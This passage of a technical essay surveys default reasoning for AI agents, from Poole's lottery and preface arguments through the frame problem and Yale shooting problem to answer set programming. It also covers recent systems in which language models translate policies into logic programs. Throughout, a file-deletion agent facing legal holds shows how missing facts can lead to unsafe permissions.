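An agent that accepts any conclusion found in at least one extension satisfies property 1, but for what Poole considered the wrong reason, since it can predict both a conclusion and its opposite. An agent that settles on one extension has consistent beliefs and can combine them, so it must arbitrarily choose at least one default to drop.

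Poole also considered a probabilistic reading by Judea Pearl, in which "birds fly" means that only an infinitesimal proportion of birds don't. Under that reading, no assignment of probabilities satisfies both the defaults and the fact in the proof. This shows that the rule base is inconsistent, which could be called a solution. Poole replied that the reading is then unsuitable for birds, since the proportion that can't fly is not infinitesimal.

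The theorem also covers defaults about several individuals. In Poole's presumption-of-innocence example, qᵢ is "suspect i is innocent". Circumscription gives up property 1, so it yields no presumption of innocence for any suspect. A court presumes each defendant innocent without inferring that nobody committed the crime, which amounts to giving up property 2.

### Why priorities do not remove the problem

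Specificity can't rank the defaults about Tweety, because they are all about birds. Counting abnormalities doesn't help either if each kind of bird is exceptional in only one respect, because Tweety then has one abnormality in every minimal model.

Designers could still rank the defaults by hand, but the situation is symmetrical, as Poole observed, and the side effect moves to whichever default ranks last. The agent concludes that Tweety flies and is a canary if color ranks last, and that she is an emu or a penguin if flying does. In the file store, the agent would conclude that f1 is an evidence copy if deletion ranked last, and that it is a cache if compression did. The designers would have ranked the rules by importance, but the agent would be using the ranking as evidence about what kind of file it has.

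Poole thought that specificity itself depends on the one-step property. We prefer "emus don't fly" to "emus are birds and birds fly" because it reaches an answer about emus in one step. The argument that Tweety flies because she is a bird is similarly direct. The argument that she doesn't fly is roundabout, and requires assuming that she is normal in every other respect to eliminate every kind of bird that flies. Poole therefore suggested comparing the arguments for and against a particular statement and preferring the more direct ones. The agent would then predict each of Tweety's typical properties individually, but might have to avoid predicting that she has them all.

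That would suit Tweety but not the person with one broken arm. Poole noted that the two examples have remarkably similar structures but call for different answers. We want the agent to keep believing that Tweety flies, even though she must be exceptional in some way, but we don't want it to believe that both arms are usable when one is broken. Likewise, when the lawyer has warned that one of two files is under hold, we don't want the agent to conclude that it can delete both.

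### Lotteries and books

Pollock argued that giving up the one-step property is right for real lotteries. Suppose a ticket costs one dollar, has one chance in a million of winning, and pays a billion dollars. Its average value is a thousand dollars, so it is a good purchase. Someone who believed outright that the ticket would lose could never have a reason to buy it, however large the prize. Etherington and colleagues disagreed, and thought it reasonable to conclude that any given ticket will lose. Pollock's argument seems the better guide for deletions, because even a tiny chance that f1 is the protected file can matter if losing that file would do enough harm.

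But circumscription goes too far here even by Pollock's standards. We usually know about a lottery only because somebody told us, so the belief that it is fair and that one ticket will win is itself a default conclusion. In some minimal models, every ticket loses and the report about the lottery is the exception, so the agent can't even conclude that the lottery is as described.

Pollock also thought that some cases with nearly the same form deserve the opposite treatment. A careful author believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that a book that long almost certainly contains a mistake. If this admission were a reason to give up each claim, nobody could learn from books, and Pollock, who had never been to Alaska, could not have justifiably believed that it exists. Similarly, if people judge colors by sight correctly 99.9% of the time, at least one of 10,000 judgments is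 almost certainly wrong, but that is no reason to distrust them all.

One difference is that a ticket must win if all the others lose, whereas the truth of an author's other claims is no evidence against the remaining one. Circumscription treats the two cases alike. Suppose the agent trusts each file's label by default, and the designers add that at least one label in the store is wrong. That is almost certainly true, but once it is added the agent can no longer rely on any label, just as one unidentified hold stopped every deletion.

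## Predicting the effects of an agent's own actions

The default rules discussed so far describe a world that does not change while the agent reasons about it. An agent that acts must also predict what its actions will change, and for this it needs a default rule about what stays the same. The obvious version of this rule fails on a story with only three steps.

### The frame problem

Suppose an agent copies f1 to a backup disk and then renames f2. A person would conclude that the copy is still on the disk, but ordinary logic doesn't yield this conclusion unless a rule states that renaming one file doesn't affect copies of other files. Such a rule is called a frame axiom, and designers may need one for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, that could mean nearly 50,000 frame axioms. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called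 it the frame problem.

An agent can't plan without some way to infer what its actions leave unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the example of typing "cat" by entering the three letters in order, a plan that works only if entering the "a" doesn't erase the "c".

McCarthy proposed to replace the frame axioms with one default, which is that a fact persists through an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. In symbols:

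holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))

The notation comes from the situation calculus, McCarthy's language for describing change. A situation s is a state of the world between events, and result(e, s) is the situation that follows if event e happens in s. The agent minimises *ab*, so it assumes that an event changes nothing unless the axioms imply a change.

### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this default on what people now call the Yale shooting problem, after the university where they worked. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. There are four axioms:

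1. holds(alive, s0)
2. holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3. holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))

By axiom 2, loading always leaves the gun loaded. By axiom 3, shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, and is an exception to the default that living people stay alive. Axiom 4 is the persistence default. No axiom covers waiting, because nothing is supposed to happen during the wait. The situations after loading, waiting and shooting are s1, s2 and s3.

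The designers expect the agent to reason forwards in time. The person is alive in s0, and nothing suggests that loading a gun kills anybody, so the person is still alive in s1. The gun is loaded in s1, and nothing suggests that waiting unloads it, so it is still loaded in s2. The agent should therefore predict that the shot will kill the person.

But the agent can also work backwards. It starts by assuming that the shot is not abnormal for "alive". By axiom 3, the gun can't have been loaded in s2. It was loaded in s1, so it must have become unloaded during the wait.

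| | Expected model | Anomalous model |
|---|---|---|
| s1, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| s2, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| s3, after shooting | dead, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| Abnormality | ab(alive, shoot, s2) | ab(loaded, wait, s1) |

(The gun stays loaded in the expected model because none of these axioms makes a shot empty it.)

Both models are minimal, counting only abnormalities in the three steps of the story. Axiom 2 makes the gun loaded in s1. If it is still loaded in s2, axiom 3 forces the abnormality found in the expected model. If it isn't, the gun has not stayed loaded, and axiom 4 forces the abnormality found in the anomalous model. Every model therefore has at least one of these two abnormalities. The expected and anomalous models have exactly one each, so a smaller set would have to be empty, which is impossible.

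The agent accepts only what holds in both outcomes, so it concludes that the person is alive in s2 but cannot determine whether the person is alive or dead in s3. Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes as extensions in Reiter's default logic, and again in a third logic that McDermott had helped design.

This tie comes from a single default that conflicts with itself, whereas such ties usually come from two conflicting rules, as in the Nixon diamond. If the agent assumes that either the wait or the shot was normal, it can deduce that the other was abnormal.

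### Checking a plan for harm

Suppose the designers forbid an agent to carry out any plan that it predicts will destroy a contract. The agent plans to mark a folder for purging, wait until the office closes, and then run a purge that deletes everything in marked folders. The folder contains the only copy of a signed contract. If the designers write the rules for these actions in the same form as the gun axioms, there is a minimal model in which the mark disappears during the wait and the contract survives. The agent therefore can't derive that the plan will destroy the contract, so the prohibition doesn't block the plan.

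The designers could instead require proof that the contract survives. The agent can't prove that either, so the requirement would stop the purge, but it would also stop plans the designers want. Many safeguards, like the gun, end something that would otherwise persist. For example, suppose someone opens a valve, waits, and then switches on a sprinkler, which puts out a fire if the valve is still open. The agent can't prove that the fire goes out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a planner built on this default will fail in this way in all but the simplest scenarios.

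In the simplest scenarios, no later effect depends on an earlier fact having persisted. If the agent copies f1, waits, and deletes the original outright, the loss of the original is the only abnormality, and the agent correctly concludes that the copy is still there.

### Postponing abnormalities

The abnormality occurs at the shot in the expected model but earlier, during the wait, in the anomalous one. Hanks and McDermott therefore suggested that the models we want are those in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. They called these models chronologically minimal, a term they took from Yoav Shoham. This works like the priorities in the canary example, except that the ranking is based on time.

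Kautz (1986), in *The Logic of Persistence*, turned the idea into a formula in the style of circumscription. A fact is clipped when it stops being true. Model M1 is at least as good as model M2 if, for every clipping in M1, M2 has either the same clipping or an earlier one that M1 lacks. The expected model is at least as good as the anomalous model because its death comes after the anomalous model's unloading. The anomalous model is not at least as good as the expected model, because the expected model has no clipping as early as the unloading. Only the expected model is minimal, so the agent concludes that the shot kills.

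Kautz also showed that assuming changes happen as late as possible can lead to an unjustified conclusion, with an example now called the stolen car problem. He leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning and learns at time 1000 that it is gone. The agent concludes that the car was there until just before he found out, even though someone could have stolen it five minutes after he parked.

The same reasoning could hide a mistake in the file store. Suppose a clerk enters a legal hold on f1 at 9 a.m., and at 5 p.m. the agent finds the entry gone. The agent concludes that the entry was there until just before 5 p.m. If asked whether the noon purge could have missed the hold, the agent answers that it couldn't have.

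Postponement can also go on forever. If the agent knows only that a disk will fail eventually, then for every model there is a better one in which the disk fails later, so no model is minimal. The agent can then derive every permission, as it could with the ring of backups, which had no extension. Kautz found that naming the unknown time avoids this, because minimisation can't change what a name refers to.

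Assuming that changes happen as late as possible is not always right, even for the gun. Hanks and McDermott remarked that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. Kautz thought that ordering changes by time often works because causes come before their effects, but that a proper solution would need a richer theory of causation.

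### Allowing only caused changes

In the anomalous model, nothing causes the gun to become unloaded. Causal theories of action rule such models out by allowing a fact to change only if an action causes the change. McCarthy (1987), in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced a version by Lifschitz with these causal laws:

- causes(load, loaded, true)
- causes(shoot, loaded, false)
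- causes(shoot, alive, false)
- precond(loaded, shoot)

The last line makes a loaded gun a precondition of a successful shot. Under the two general axioms that complete the theory, a successful action gives each fact it affects the value that the action causes, and every other fact keeps its old value. The agent minimises *causes* and *precond* instead of *ab*.

This breaks the tie. In the old axioms, each abnormality belonged to one moment, so the agent could avoid one at the shot by accepting one during the wait. The causal laws are given as facts, and the agent can't remove any of them by adding a law that waiting unloads guns. It therefore adds no such law and concludes that the gun stays loaded and the shot kills.

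Minimising *precond* again assumes, as in the rowboat example, that nothing unlisted gets in the way. As McCarthy noted, the axioms don't mention bulletproof vests, so the agent ignores that possibility and concludes that the victim dies. We normally want predictions to work this way, but the assumption is less welcome when the agent is relying on the action to prevent harm, as with the sprinkler.

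In the stolen car problem, the agent parks a car, does nothing but wait, one minute at a time, and after 1,000 minutes finds the car gone. Under Lifschitz's axioms, some action must have affected the car. The agent has only waited, so it must adopt a new causal law that waiting makes the parked car disappear. Because a causal law applies at all times, the agent concludes that the car vanished in the first minute and will vanish again the next time it parks the car and waits. Chronological minimisation instead places the theft at the last moment, but there is no evidence for either time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Leora Morgenstern likewise objected that early causal theories fail at reasoning about the past.

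Indirect effects are another difficulty. The encyclopedia describes a car whose engine runs whenever the ignition is on and the battery isn't dead. Initially, the ignition and engine are off and the battery is fine, so the agent should predict that turning on the ignition will start the engine. But the rule also implies that if the ignition is on and the engine isn't running, the battery is dead. That inference is useful for explaining why a car won't start, but an agent that uses it for prediction can't rule out that turning on the ignition will drain the battery.

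Hudson Turner's causal theory avoids these unintended conclusions by using causal laws that run only from causes to effects. A model is acceptable only if everything true in it has a cause, which can be an action, an indirect effect of an action, or the persistence of something already caused. A dead battery after the key turns has no such cause, and neither does an unloaded gun after a wait, so the theory rejects models that contain either.

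### Keeping the persistence default

Other repairs keep the default and change how the agent may use it. In the usual policy, the agent may vary which facts hold in a situation. Andrew Baker's *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus* holds these facts fixed and lets the agent vary *result*, which gives the situation an event leads to. A further axiom guarantees that a situation exists for every consistent combination of facts. There is therefore always a situation in which the person is alive and the gun is loaded, and shooting in that situation is abnormal whether or not anybody ever reaches it. Assuming that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait no longer avoids an abnormality, so it only adds one.

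In default logic, Paul Morris removed the anomalous extension with a slight change to the original rules. The persistence axiom can itself become a default:

holds(f, s) : ¬ab(f, e, s) / holds(f, result(e, s))

Without axiom 4, the agent can no longer infer that something was abnormal from the fact that it changed. If we guess an extension in which the gun becomes unloaded, we can't prove ab(loaded, wait, s1) in it, so the default applies and the gun stays loaded, which contradicts the guess.

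*Reasoning about Action* (2011) reports Turner's finding that Morris's version is unsound, meaning it allows conclusions it shouldn't. With the default above, this could happen when the agent doesn't know whether the gun is loaded and considers shooting immediately. It can't prove that the shot would be abnormal for "alive", so it concludes that the person would survive and then, by axiom 3, that the gun isn't loaded. This is worse than the original problem for an agent that checks its plans for harm, because the agent previously had no proof either way and now has a proof that a dangerous act is safe.

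Turner traced the anomalous extensions to reasoning backwards in time and proposed a different formalisation for both default logic and logic programs. Rules in a logic program only derive conclusions from conditions, which blocks this backward reasoning. *Disjunctive Logic Programs with Inheritance* encodes the shooting story this way, and its program yields only the intended outcome.

encodes the shooting story in this way, and its program yields only the intended outcome.

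### Listing every way a fact can change

Reiter's solution does without a default. For each fact, the designers write a successor state axiom, which gives the exact conditions under which the fact holds after an action. If a shot also empties the gun, the axioms for the story are:

- holds(loaded, result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (holds(loaded, s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)
- holds(alive, result(a, s)) ↔ holds(alive, s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ holds(loaded, s))

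The gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action wasn't shooting. Waiting isn't shooting, so the gun is still loaded in s2, and by the second axiom the person is not alive in s3. The agent proves this by ordinary logic. The designers also need only one axiom per fact, instead of one for each pair of action and fact.

The drawback of each axiom is its "only if" half, which De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, call a strong completeness assumption because it allows a fact to change only in the ways the designers have listed. A robot that opens a door can safely conclude that the door will stay open until the robot closes it only if nobody else is in the building. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed a related method for worlds with fully specified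 actions, such as a room in which a man, a robot and a cat are the only possible agents.

A company's file store is not such a world. Suppose the axiom for legal holds lists only the agent's own actions, none of which places a hold. If f1 was not under hold on Monday, the agent can prove that it is not under hold on Friday, even if the legal department has placed a hold on it in between. The agent reaches the same unintended conclusion as before, but now without any default. One advantage is that Poole and Mackworth's method of tracing a false answer back to a false sentence works again, and it leads to the axiom about holds.

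If a successor state axiom allows the car to leave only when the agent drives it away, then finding the car stolen contradicts the rule base, and in ordinary logic every conclusion follows from a contradiction.

De Giacomo and Levesque attach a condition, called a guard, to each axiom. If the robot is alone in the building, its own actions determine whether the door is open. If it isn't alone, the axiom doesn't apply, and the robot has to use a sensor. They point out that a security robot that closes a door and later finds it open could infer that it is not alone, whereas without the guard this observation would have contradicted the axiom. In the file store, a guard could limit the axiom about holds to periods when nobody can enter a hold. The agent would then have to establish that it was in such a period, and assuming this by default would bring back the original problem.

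### Hanks and McDermott's pessimism

Hanks and McDermott concluded that the nonmonotonic logics of the time were inherently incapable of representing this kind of reasoning, and they called the claim that circumscription solves the frame problem "wishful thinking". They knew that Shoham and Lifschitz were already working on repairs, including a form of circumscription in which designers could give earlier abnormalities priority. They objected that somebody first has to work out which models are right, and then find a complicated axiom that selects them. In their view, the criterion for choosing the models already determines the conclusions, so the axiom adds nothing unless people can use it to derive something they didn't already know. They thought that for a large rule base it is very hard to work out what follows from such an axiom, and that the results may not be what anyone intended.

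Hanks had also written a program that got the shooting story right by working forward in time to compute what persists. He argued that logic would look less attractive as a language for AI if a program was the only good description of the reasoning. Kautz replied that such pessimism "may be premature", and his formula expresses in logic the order in which the program works.

The later repairs refute the claim that logic can't represent the story, but the objection about criteria has held up better. Time order, causal laws and successor state axioms all give the expected answer because people who knew that answer supplied the missing knowledge, and the basic version of each fails on the stolen car problem. Researchers have since collected many similar scenarios, including the Hiding Turkey and the Russian Turkey, and expect a good theory to handle all of them. This test is sensible, but it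 can reveal an unintended conclusion only when people already agree on the story's outcome. McCarthy thought that Lifschitz's axioms worked well on the shooting problem, but he wrote that it remained to be seen whether anyone could write a large body of common sense knowledge in that form "without getting other unpleasant surprises".

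## Missing facts in answer set programs

Rules in a logic program run in one direction, from conditions to a conclusion. Turner used this to keep the agent from reasoning backwards about the gun. Answer set programming is a widely used way to run such rules. The designers write their default rules and facts as a program, and a solver such as clingo computes the sets of conclusions that the program supports, called answer sets or stable models.

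Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, distinguishes two uses of answer set programs. Each answer set is a solution when the program encodes a puzzle or other search problem, but a set of beliefs the agent might reasonably hold when the program represents an agent's knowledge. Because both uses share the same solver, people can carry over to agents a habit that is harmless with puzzles, such as taking whichever answer set is most convenient.

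### Computing an answer set

As a logic program, the file store looks like this, with a hold recorded on f2:

- may_delete(X) ← temporary(X), not ab(X)
- ab(X) ← hold(X)
- temporary(f1)
- temporary(f2)
- hold(f2)

The comma means "and". The operator *not* is negation as failure, so "not ab(X)" succeeds if ab(X) cannot be derived. Before solving, the software replaces X with the name of each file, which turns each rule into two rules without variables.

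Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, defined answer sets in 1988 by a guess and a check, much as Reiter had defined extensions. Given a guess M, they simplify the program in two steps:

1. Delete every rule that contains "not C" for some C in M.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.

The result is called the reduct. It contains no negation, so applying its rules until they add nothing new always produces the same set of facts. If that set is exactly M, then M is an answer set.

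Suppose M contains the three facts plus ab(f2) and may_delete(f1). The reduct omits the deletion rule for f2 because that rule contains "not ab(f2)" and ab(f2) is in M. It keeps the deletion rule for f1 without the "not" condition, leaving may_delete(f1) ← temporary(f1). Applying the reduct's rules to the facts adds only ab(f2) and may_delete(f1). The result is exactly M, so M is an answer set.

Another guess is that both files are abnormal and the agent may delete neither. This guess removes both deletion rules. The remaining rules yield ab(f2), but they don't yield ab(f1) because f1 has no hold, so the guess fails. In ordinary logic, the guess would be a model of the rules, and removing anything from it would break one of them. Gelfond and Lifschitz proved that every answer set is minimal in this sense. But a minimal model may not be an answer set, because each member of an answer set also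 needs a fact or rule to support it.

A program can also have several answer sets or none. Written as a program, the ring of three backups has no answer set, just as it had no extension. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, use a ring of the same shape to show how the answer to a question can depend on the meaning of *not*. They ask whether a further statement that depends on the ring is true. A sceptical reasoner answers "yes", as it would to any question when there are no answer sets, and a credulous one answers "no". Under the well-founded semantics, which has a third truth value, the statement is undefined. The standard search procedure of Prolog, an older logic programming language, never finishes.

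### A hold that nobody entered

Suppose that f1 is also under hold, but nobody has entered this fact. The program is unchanged, so the agent may still delete f1. The only rule that could derive ab(f1) requires hold(f1), and nothing in the program yields hold(f1), so "not ab(f1)" succeeds and the permission follows. The solver is working correctly, but the missing entry has the same effect as a clearance from the legal department.

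Under a looser reading of *not*, the agent could delete even f2, despite its recorded hold. *PrologMCP* (2026) describes a tool interface that lets language models use Prolog. One of its prompts defines "not X" in a rule's condition as true if nobody stated X at the start, even if other rules establish X. In the file store, the hold rule derives *ab* and nobody states it directly, so "not *ab*" would be true for f2.

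The program differs from circumscription in what it implies about the hold itself. If *hold* can vary, circumscription makes "f1 is not under hold" true in every minimal model, so the agent asserts it. The answer set lacks hold(f1) but doesn't state that f1 is not under hold. Lierler describes two conventions for interpreting a missing fact, both from Gelfond and Lifschitz. In 1988, they treated anything missing from the answer set as false, so the answer to "Is f1 under hold?" would be "no". In 1991, they let answer sets also contain explicit negative statements. If an answer set contains neither hold(f1) nor its negation, the answer is "unknown".

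Under the 1991 convention, the agent can derive permission to delete f1 and still tell a lawyer that it doesn't know whether f1 is under hold. A semi-normal default gave the same result until the designers added the strict rule against deleting held files, which let the agent infer that f1 was not under hold. A logic program doesn't allow that inference. As Lierler explains, its rules are inference rules, so "if held, then not deletable" can't also be used as "if deletable, then not held". This makes the agent's answer to the lawyer more accurate but doesn't reduce the risk that it will delete f1.

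### Requiring evidence that no hold exists

In *Classical negation in logic programs and disjunctive databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz added a second kind of negation, strong negation, to deal with incomplete information. It is written ¬p, or -p in a solver's notation. According to *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), "not p" is true if we fail to prove p, whereas -p requires an explicit rule or fact that establishes it.

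McCarthy's example is a school bus that may cross a railway line if no train is coming. With negation as failure, the driver may cross if there is no information about a train, which would include driving in thick fog. With strong negation, the driver has to know that no train is coming. The equivalent deletion rule for the file store is:

may_delete(X) ← temporary(X), ¬hold(X)

The agent now does not delete f1 until the rule base contains or implies "f1 is not under hold". The drawback is that it stops whenever this evidence is missing, whether a hold exists or nobody has checked for one. As with circumscription when *hold* is fixed, somebody has to supply either a negative fact for each file to be deleted or rules that yield such facts.

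A designer who is tired of an idle agent could avoid this work by adding one line:

¬hold(X) ← not hold(X)

The rule ¬hold(X) ← not hold(X) follows the form that Gelfond and Lifschitz gave for the closed-world assumption on a single predicate. It makes ¬hold(X) and not hold(X) interchangeable in the conditions of other rules, so the agent may again delete f1. Anyone reading only the deletion rule would still think that it required evidence that there was no hold. A safer rule is ¬hold(X) ← reviewed(X), not hold(X), which treats a missing hold as evidence only for files that the legal department has reviewed. This requires someone to review the files, and the agent may still delete a file if a hold was placed after the review but never entered.

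Designers can also choose the kind of negation separately for each exception. In the rule may_delete(X) ← temporary(X), ¬hold(X), not ab(X), the agent needs evidence that there is no legal hold but assumes that nothing else is wrong. It therefore doesn't have to rule out every exception, which was Poole's objection. Designers still have to know in advance which exceptions are serious enough to need evidence.

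Strong negation can also protect prohibitions. In the original program, f2 is safe only because no rule permits deleting it. If another team adds a rule that the agent may delete any file more than seven years old, and f2 is that old, f2 is no longer protected. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) rejects such prohibitions because any later extension of the policy can undo them. It proposes instead making a prohibited situation incompatible with the policy, so that allowing it would make every statement derivable.

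*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses AOPL, a policy language that lets designers state explicitly that an action is not permitted, either strictly or "normally". In the file store, the strict version is ¬may_delete(X) ← hold(X). The other team's rule would then contradict it for f2, leaving the program with no consistent answer set, and somebody would have to look into the conflict. The prohibition would have no effect on f1, because nobody has recorded its hold.

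### Three ways to write the lawyer's warning

Logic programs are also sensitive to how someone writes an either-or fact. Take the original deletion rule, with no holds recorded, and the lawyer's warning that f1 or f2 is under hold. A programmer could write the warning in at least three ways:

- **hold(f1) or hold(f2)**. This gives two answer sets, one with a hold on f1 and permission to delete f2, and the other the reverse. A sceptical agent deletes neither file.
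- **← not hold(f1), not hold(f2)**. This is a constraint, which rejects any answer set that contains neither hold. The program has only one answer set, and it contains neither, so no answer set is left.
- **hold(f2) ← ¬hold(f1)**, and the same rule with the files swapped. Neither rule ever applies, because the program doesn't contain or derive any strong negation. The agent may delete both files.

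All three versions mean the same thing if their arrows and negations are read as in ordinary logic. In a logic program, the first protects the files, the second stops the program from working, and the third has no effect. The third is the most dangerous because it looks like a correct record of the warning and the solver reports no problem.

### Policies that a language model translates

Most companies have their policies in ordinary language, and few employees can write logic programs. Several recent systems therefore use a language model as the translator. In August 2026, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, tested one that works as follows:

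1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, reads the policy once and writes an answer set program, along with a list of the facts that the program needs.
2. For each query, a second model extracts those facts from the user's text. It sees the list but not the policy.
3. Ordinary software adds the facts to the program, and clingo computes the answer sets.
4. Further software turns the result into a decision, such as a fee in dollars.

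Nair and colleagues tried four models as the fact extractor, ranging in size from Granite-4.1 8B to GPT-OSS 120B. In the airline domain, the system had to calculate the total cost of a ticket and checked bags. In the tax domain, it had to calculate the income tax that a person or family owed. In the basketball domain, it had to find violations of the NBA's salary rules, and in the fourth domain, it had to classify messages as safe or unsafe under a workplace policy. For comparison, they also gave the same four models the whole policy in a prompt and asked for the decision directly. The table shows the range across the models, using each model's better result where there were two versions of the prompt.

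| Domain | Queries | Correct with the policy in the prompt | Correct with the logic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 300 | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 300 | 0–10% | 31% |
| NBA transactions | 216 | 25–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace policy | 300 | 95–96% | 93–97% |

On the airline queries, the system also beat published results for models that translate policies into ordinary program code. Nair and colleagues reported 40% for the best of those models. The logic program made no real difference for the workplace policy, because that policy's rules are simple and the hard part is judging what a message means, which the extractor has to do anyway.

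The low tax scores probably come more from the translated policy than from the extractors. All four models scored 31% overall, and their scores also matched at each level of difficulty (58%, 28% and 7%). Models of such different sizes are unlikely to make the same number of extraction errors, but they all used the same program. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may not cover a policy completely and that some of their domains have known gaps. A test like this can reveal a gap if a query depends on the missing rule and has a known correct answer.

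The robustness test by Nair and colleagues can't reveal much about missing facts. They reworded each query in six ways, for instance by making it longer, more cheerful or more frustrated, or by adding misleading context. They checked that the rewording kept the meaning, so none of the six was meant to remove a fact that the decision needed. A test for the failure in the file store would remove such a fact, then check whether the system asked for it or went ahead without it.

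The design makes the system likely to go ahead when facts are missing. The translation prompt includes an instruction to use negation as failure wherever the policy implies a default outcome. Nair and colleagues consider it an advantage that the defaults yield "the most likely outcomes" when a query is incomplete. But clingo here returns whatever outcome the translator made the default, without estimating how likely it is. That outcome may not be the common one, and for a legal hold, even a rare exception matters. Nair and colleagues also suggest asking the user for missing information, which would help if the system could recognise that something was missing.

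An extractor can hide a missing fact by filling it in incorrectly. For a passenger flying from Wuhan to Portland, Granite recorded the route as "U.S.", and the solver calculated a charge of $2,249 instead of $2,314. Granite made the same mistake with Toronto, Tokyo and Nagoya. Strong negation would not have helped, because the solver received a definite but false fact.

In the airline domain, 94 of the 300 queries had more than one answer set: 64 had two and 30 had three. The policy did not specify which bag was free when a passenger had several of different weights. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the answer set with the lowest cost. The benchmark's answers evidently follow the same convention, since the best extractor scored 100%. The accuracy figures therefore don't show that this choice had to be made.

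Choosing the cheapest option is reasonable for baggage, where the answer sets are different ways of applying the fee rules and the passenger would presumably choose the cheapest too. In the file store, the answer sets are different possibilities about which file is under hold. If the designers told the solver to choose the answer set that frees the most disk space, the lawyer's warning about f1 and f2 would no longer protect both files. The agent would delete the larger one, even though a file's size is no evidence about whether it is under hold.

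### Language models that correct their own programs

Nair and colleagues' translator writes each program once. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026), the model writes a program, clingo runs it, and the model reads the output and either accepts the result or rewrites the program, up to ten times. The model gets no worked examples and no instructions specific to the type of problem. In late 2025, Ishay and Lee tested five models on 1,000 problems from six benchmarks, including logic puzzles, unusual Sudokus, planning, and reasoning with defaults.

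The models averaged 51.3% accuracy when they answered directly, 54.6% when they wrote programs without revising them, and 78.0% when they could revise the programs using feedback. Most of the gain therefore came from the feedback. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 93.9%.

Two of the benchmarks are directly relevant to default rules. MultiLogicNMR contains problems with several possible sets of conclusions, and the models must determine what holds in all of them (sceptical questions) or in at least one (credulous questions). Writing programs raised average accuracy from 59.0% to 90.5% on the sceptical questions and from 52.9% to 81.0% on the credulous ones. In BoardgameQA, rules conflict but their priorities are given in the text, and the models scored slightly higher without a solver (84.7%) than with one (82.4%).

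These benchmarks would reveal a default that the model had written wrongly, or confusion in a program between "in every answer set" and "in some answer set". They would miss a hold that nobody had entered, because the correct answer to each problem depends only on the problem's text.

Ishay and Lee also replaced clingo with a monotonic solver, which cannot directly express negation as failure. Accuracy on MultiLogicNMR fell to about 35%, barely above chance, and the system answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the sceptical questions. The benchmark rightly counts most of those answers as failures. Answering "unknown" when asked whether the agent may delete f1 would have saved the file, but an agent that gave this answer to almost every question would not be worth running.

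Revision fixes some errors much better than others. On the puzzle and Sudoku benchmarks, Ishay and Lee counted the errors in the final programs of the four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering:

| Error in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| It does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| It takes too long | 17 | 9 |
| It has no answer set | 116 | 104 |
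| It has an answer set, but a wrong one | 117 | 127 |

The number of programs with wrong answer sets rose slightly, probably because fixing the syntax exposed existing mistakes. The models also accepted wrong results. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3, the only non-reasoning model.

For a puzzle, the model can check the answer set against the clues. If it leaves out the clue that the lawyer lives in house 1, the solver may put the lawyer in house 3, but rereading the clues would reveal the error. Leaving out the hold rule also produces an answer set, one that allows the agent to delete f1 and f2. The model might notice the missing exception if it reread the policy. But if the program includes the rule and omits the fact that f1 is on hold, the model can't find the omission by rereading the policy or the program.

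### Exceptions that disappear without an error

Some systems can lose an exception after a language model has written it. In *LOGicalThought*, Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write default rules, and rules that override them, for a reasoner called ErgoAI. Their system tries to repair syntax errors, then discards whatever still doesn't compile. They recognise that this could remove important information, so they give the whole surviving program, as well as the answers computed from it, to the model that makes the final decision.

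In a rule base with defaults, discarding a broken rule can add permissions. If the deletion rule compiles but the hold rule doesn't, no file in the store ever counts as abnormal, so the agent is permitted to delete even f2, whose hold is on record.

A rule can also compile and still never apply. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a wrong assumption about the deployment, such as the name of a field in a tool's output, can produce a rule that never matches anything and raises no error. A common cause, reported in *PolicyKG* (2026), is that a language model translating a policy directly into formal constraints invents property names that the institution's data doesn't use. If the document system records "legal_hold" and the program looks for "hold", the agent will find no holds even when every one is on record.

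*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* checks a translated policy by comparing its decisions with those of a language model that reads the original policy. The comparison covers decisions from observed runs, so it can miss a broken hold rule if none of those runs involved a held file. The same model also translates the policy, so it may misread the policy in the same way both times.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests this kind of overlap for access-control rules, using a check that translates the extracted rules back into ordinary language. Of the 31 remaining errors, all of them misreadings rather than format errors, the check found 26 when the judge was the same model as the extractor and 24 when it came from another model family, so an independent judge did not do better there. A check like this can find an exception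 that the translator left out of the rules, but not a field name that is wrong only because it doesn't match the company's database, or a hold that is still in somebody's inbox.

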